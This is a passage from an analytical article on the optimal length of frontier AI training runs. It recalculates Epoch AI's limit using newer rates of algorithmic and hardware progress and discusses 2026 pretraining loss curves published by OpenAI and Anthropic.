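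A mistake in the recipe is more expensive, because it can spoil the whole run. Sevilla told Filan about an interview in which Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, warned that a very long training run could go horribly wrong. Hassabis preferred to learn gradually from larger and larger models. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, similarly said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that a lab should be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a large run.

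These remarks are the closest thing to direct evidence from leading labs. They partly support Epoch, because they also describe developers who hold back a big run until they have a better recipe. But in Epoch's model the better recipe comes with time, whereas Douglas was describing experiments that a lab has to run itself. Denain and Wu's finding that final runs make up a low share of spending fits his description, since much of the rest goes to scaling experiments and other research.

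Pressure to release is the explanation most clearly about calendar time. According to Transformer, OpenAI could have waited another year for a much larger GPT-5 but was under market pressure to release something better by summer 2025. This is an outside account of one decision, and Sevilla's comment reports an impression of the industry, so neither shows how a lab set the length of a particular run. The arithmetic still supports both accounts. A lab that stops after three months could get a third more compute from the same chips by training for a fourth. At Epoch's 2022 rates, a month of progress in chips and algorithms adds only about 7%, so a lab that stops that early must have some other strong reason not to wait.

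## The limit recalculated with newer rates of progress

Epoch's limit, in months, is 12 divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of algorithms and hardware, expressed as natural logarithms. Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman redid the calculation for Epoch AI in July 2025. They put algorithmic progress at 3 times a year (with a confidence interval of 2 to 6) and growth in hardware price-performance at 1.35 times (1.25 to 1.47). The logarithms are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the limit is 8.6 months. Its interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, just below the 2022 limit of 14.6 months. Nearly all of the change comes from algorithms, since the 2022 article had already put hardware progress at 1.32 times a year.

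Emberson and Edelman left out growing budgets because they thought developers could add newly bought chips during a run. But the case that Epoch added to the original article in 2026 shows that budgets can be left out only if algorithms don't improve. With the 2025 rates, the limit in that case is about 6.6 months if spending on a run grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, as Epoch estimated in 2022, and 7.3 months if it grows by a factor of 1.8.

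### How much depends on algorithmic progress

Varying the rate of hardware progress across its whole interval moves the limit only between 8.1 and 9.1 months, so the table below keeps it at 1.35 times a year and varies algorithmic progress instead. Epoch AI published only the 8.6-month figure, and the others are new calculations using its formula. The last two columns give the share of the best attainable effective compute that a run of each length would yield.

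| Algorithmic progress per year | Optimal run length | Yield of a 3-month run | Yield of a 15-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12.1 months | 53% | 98% |
| 3 times | 8.6 months | 67% | 83% |
| 6 times | 5.7 months | 84% | 52% |
| 10 times | 4.6 months | 92% | 34% |
| 40 times | 3.0 months | 100% | 9% |

Three-month training runs would be at the limit only if algorithms improved about 40-fold a year. At Epoch AI's central estimate of algorithmic progress, runs of that length give up a third of the attainable effective compute, which is less than the 2022 inputs implied but still a large loss to explain. Exceeding the limit also still carries only a modest penalty, since a developer who trained for 15 months could match a rival who trained for the optimal time by spending about 21% more.

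### Where the threefold estimate comes from

The figure of 3 times a year goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and fitted an equation for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In simplified notation it is

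loss = (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt)

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the time in years. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. Each year of progress has the same effect as enlarging the model and the dataset by fixed percentages. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of algorithmic progress is p/α + q/β.

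By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which Epoch AI rounded up to 3. The unrounded figure would give a limit of 9.3 months.

The estimate covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, whereas the formula requires the rate of progress at the time a run starts. The estimate also assumes that a year of progress saves the same share of compute in small and large runs. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of their equation. Some versions that let the benefits of scale change over time fitted almost as well as the one they chose.

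### Later estimates

The lowest of the newer estimates comes from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took the public training recipe and the public dataset typical of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year, which gives a limit of 12.9 months.

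Leading labs are probably progressing faster than that. The experiments went up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, while Grok 3 used about 35 million times as much, and they left out whatever labs keep secret. Many innovations also help more in larger runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a change in network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

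The large share for data affects the limit in another way, because a developer can switch to better data during a run more easily than to a new network. Suppose that developers could adopt every improvement in data midway, for the training still to come, but had to fix the model's design at the start. With h, m and d for the growth rates of hardware, models and data, the optimal length L solves

e^(dL) = 1 + d/(h + m)

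With Patel and Han's rates, the limit is 17 months, longer than the original. The calculation assumes that labs can adopt all new data freely, which they can't, but it shows that using a single rate of algorithmic progress leaves out a distinction that affects run length.

Other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale and finds rates above earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates much faster progress. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Those rates would put the limit between 2.7 and 3.9 months, close to the length of actual runs.

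The match may be misleading because the estimate measures the cost of reaching a level that another developer has already reached. Followers can learn from a stronger model's outputs, which a lab at the frontier can't do. The estimate also includes post-training, and a lab can apply new post-training methods after a long pretraining run ends. One reader who commented on the same LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, found a factor of 16 to 26 plausible for the falling cost of a benchmark score but too high for algorithmic progress itself.

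Whether progress has a steady rate is also disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of the past gain to the arrival in 2017 and 2018 of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and to a 2022 correction in how developers balanced model size against data. If progress comes in rare leaps, an average rate is a poor guide to any particular year. In a year without a leap, better hardware would be the only reason to wait, and hardware progress alone would allow runs of 40 months.

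*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to that post, lists many smaller changes in recent open models, including more efficient forms of attention and a new optimizer, but the list doesn't show how much compute each change saved. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* provides some small-scale evidence from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Almost all of the algorithmic gains in the contest came from needing fewer operations, so the kind of progress that Epoch's formula requires continued after 2022.

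Most of this evidence supports a limit shorter than Epoch's 2022 figure. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, algorithmic progress would have to slow to a factor of 1.7 a year for the limit to return to 14.6 months. The main exception is if developers can adopt much of that algorithmic progress midway through a run.

### Whether runs are still getting longer

The 2025 update also forecast when runs would reach the limit. Epoch AI started with language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by compute at publication, and fitted an exponential trend to the 38 with an estimated training time. Runs had lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year (1.3 to 1.5). At that pace they would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. The interval around that date, August 2025 to September 2029, allows for uncertainty in both the trend and the limit.

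Working back from that date gives the run length that the trend implies for earlier models:

| Date | Implied by the trend | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.1 months | 3.1 months (GPT-4) |
| February 2025 | 4.0 months | 3.0 months (Grok 3) |
| December 2026 | 7.5 months | 3 to 4 months (outside estimates for the largest runs) |

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives the last entry as the usual outside estimate, which is much weaker evidence than a disclosed duration. The first two entries are more informative. Runs should have nearly doubled in length between GPT-4 and Grok 3, but the six largest models with known training times show no increase.

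A sample can show steady growth in training time even when its largest recent models don't, because of its starting date. Shorter runs in the early 2020s pull down the left end of the fitted line, so the line keeps rising even if training times later level off. Epoch AI estimated that training time grew by a factor of 1.53 a year from 2018, and 1.4 a year from 2020. Among the largest models since GPT-4, growth has been about zero. With only 38 models and few recent disclosures, this plateau was unlikely to show up in the fit.

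Frontier training runs have therefore probably stopped getting longer, and they may have stopped before Epoch AI published its forecast. Grok 5 alone would change that conclusion if it came from one of xAI's April 2026 runs, because its training would then have exceeded the 2025 limit, though not the original one. If typical runs started to lengthen again from three or four months, at 1.4 times a year, they would reach 8.6 months between early 2029 and early 2030.

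Epoch AI cared about the crossing because longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Multiplying its estimates of yearly growth in the number of chips, their speed and training time gives compute growth of 3.6 times a year. Without longer runs, that drops to 2.4 times. Over three years, compute would grow about 13-fold instead of 48-fold. To make up the difference, developers would have to multiply the number of chips by 2.6 each year instead of 1.7, by building clusters faster or by spreading one run across several.

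Developers seem to have kept increasing training compute for a while without lengthening their runs. Less than two years after GPT-4, Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute in a run of about the same length. That is growth of over four times a year. The comparison involves only two models from different companies, but it shows that compute growth in the largest runs need not slow as soon as runs stop getting longer.

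### What the acceleration of 2026 means for the limit

In November 2026 OpenAI released a record that seems to offer a newer rate of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's base models on OpenAI code that the company had kept out of their training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A lower loss is better.

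GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record of losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

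Multiplying Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress by seven would be a mistake, because algorithmic progress is a saving in compute at a fixed level of performance, while loss also falls when a lab trains a larger model on more data. OpenAI's chart doesn't include training compute, and Raschka wished for a version that did. Even the growth in effective compute is uncertain without knowing how this loss responds to scale. If a tenfold increase in effective compute lowered the loss by 0.08, the recent pace would mean growth of about 90 times a year, compared with about 9 times if it lowered the loss by 0.16. Both figures would include the effects of bigger clusters as well as better algorithms.

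The test data add some doubt because they consist of code, so a lab could lower the loss by putting more code in its training mix. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, but thezvi doubted that it was.

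gw offers a simpler explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and then used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. The record fits this well, since thezvi points out that pretraining loss had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average fall was only about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the pace since February.

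Anthropic's data show a milder acceleration. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki with Anthropic's loss curve, which uses a different scale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the values. Loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, with the November value coming from an unreleased model. This rate is about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times the earlier one.

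Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms. The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, though Nesov replied there that the largest Claude models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Grok 3 had used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, so the disclosure is good evidence that algorithms kept improving quickly, though it doesn't show how quickly. It also weakens one reason to expect longer runs, because 10²⁶ FLOP takes only about 26 days at the average pace of Grok 3's training.

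If algorithms at leading labs now improve tenfold a year, the limit is 4.6 months and a three-month run loses only 8% of the attainable effective compute. If the progress in 2026 came mostly from the release of delayed research, the long-run rate may still be near threefold a year and the limit near 8.6 months. In that case, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to delay a large run until the research was ready, and less reason to delay once it had used that research.
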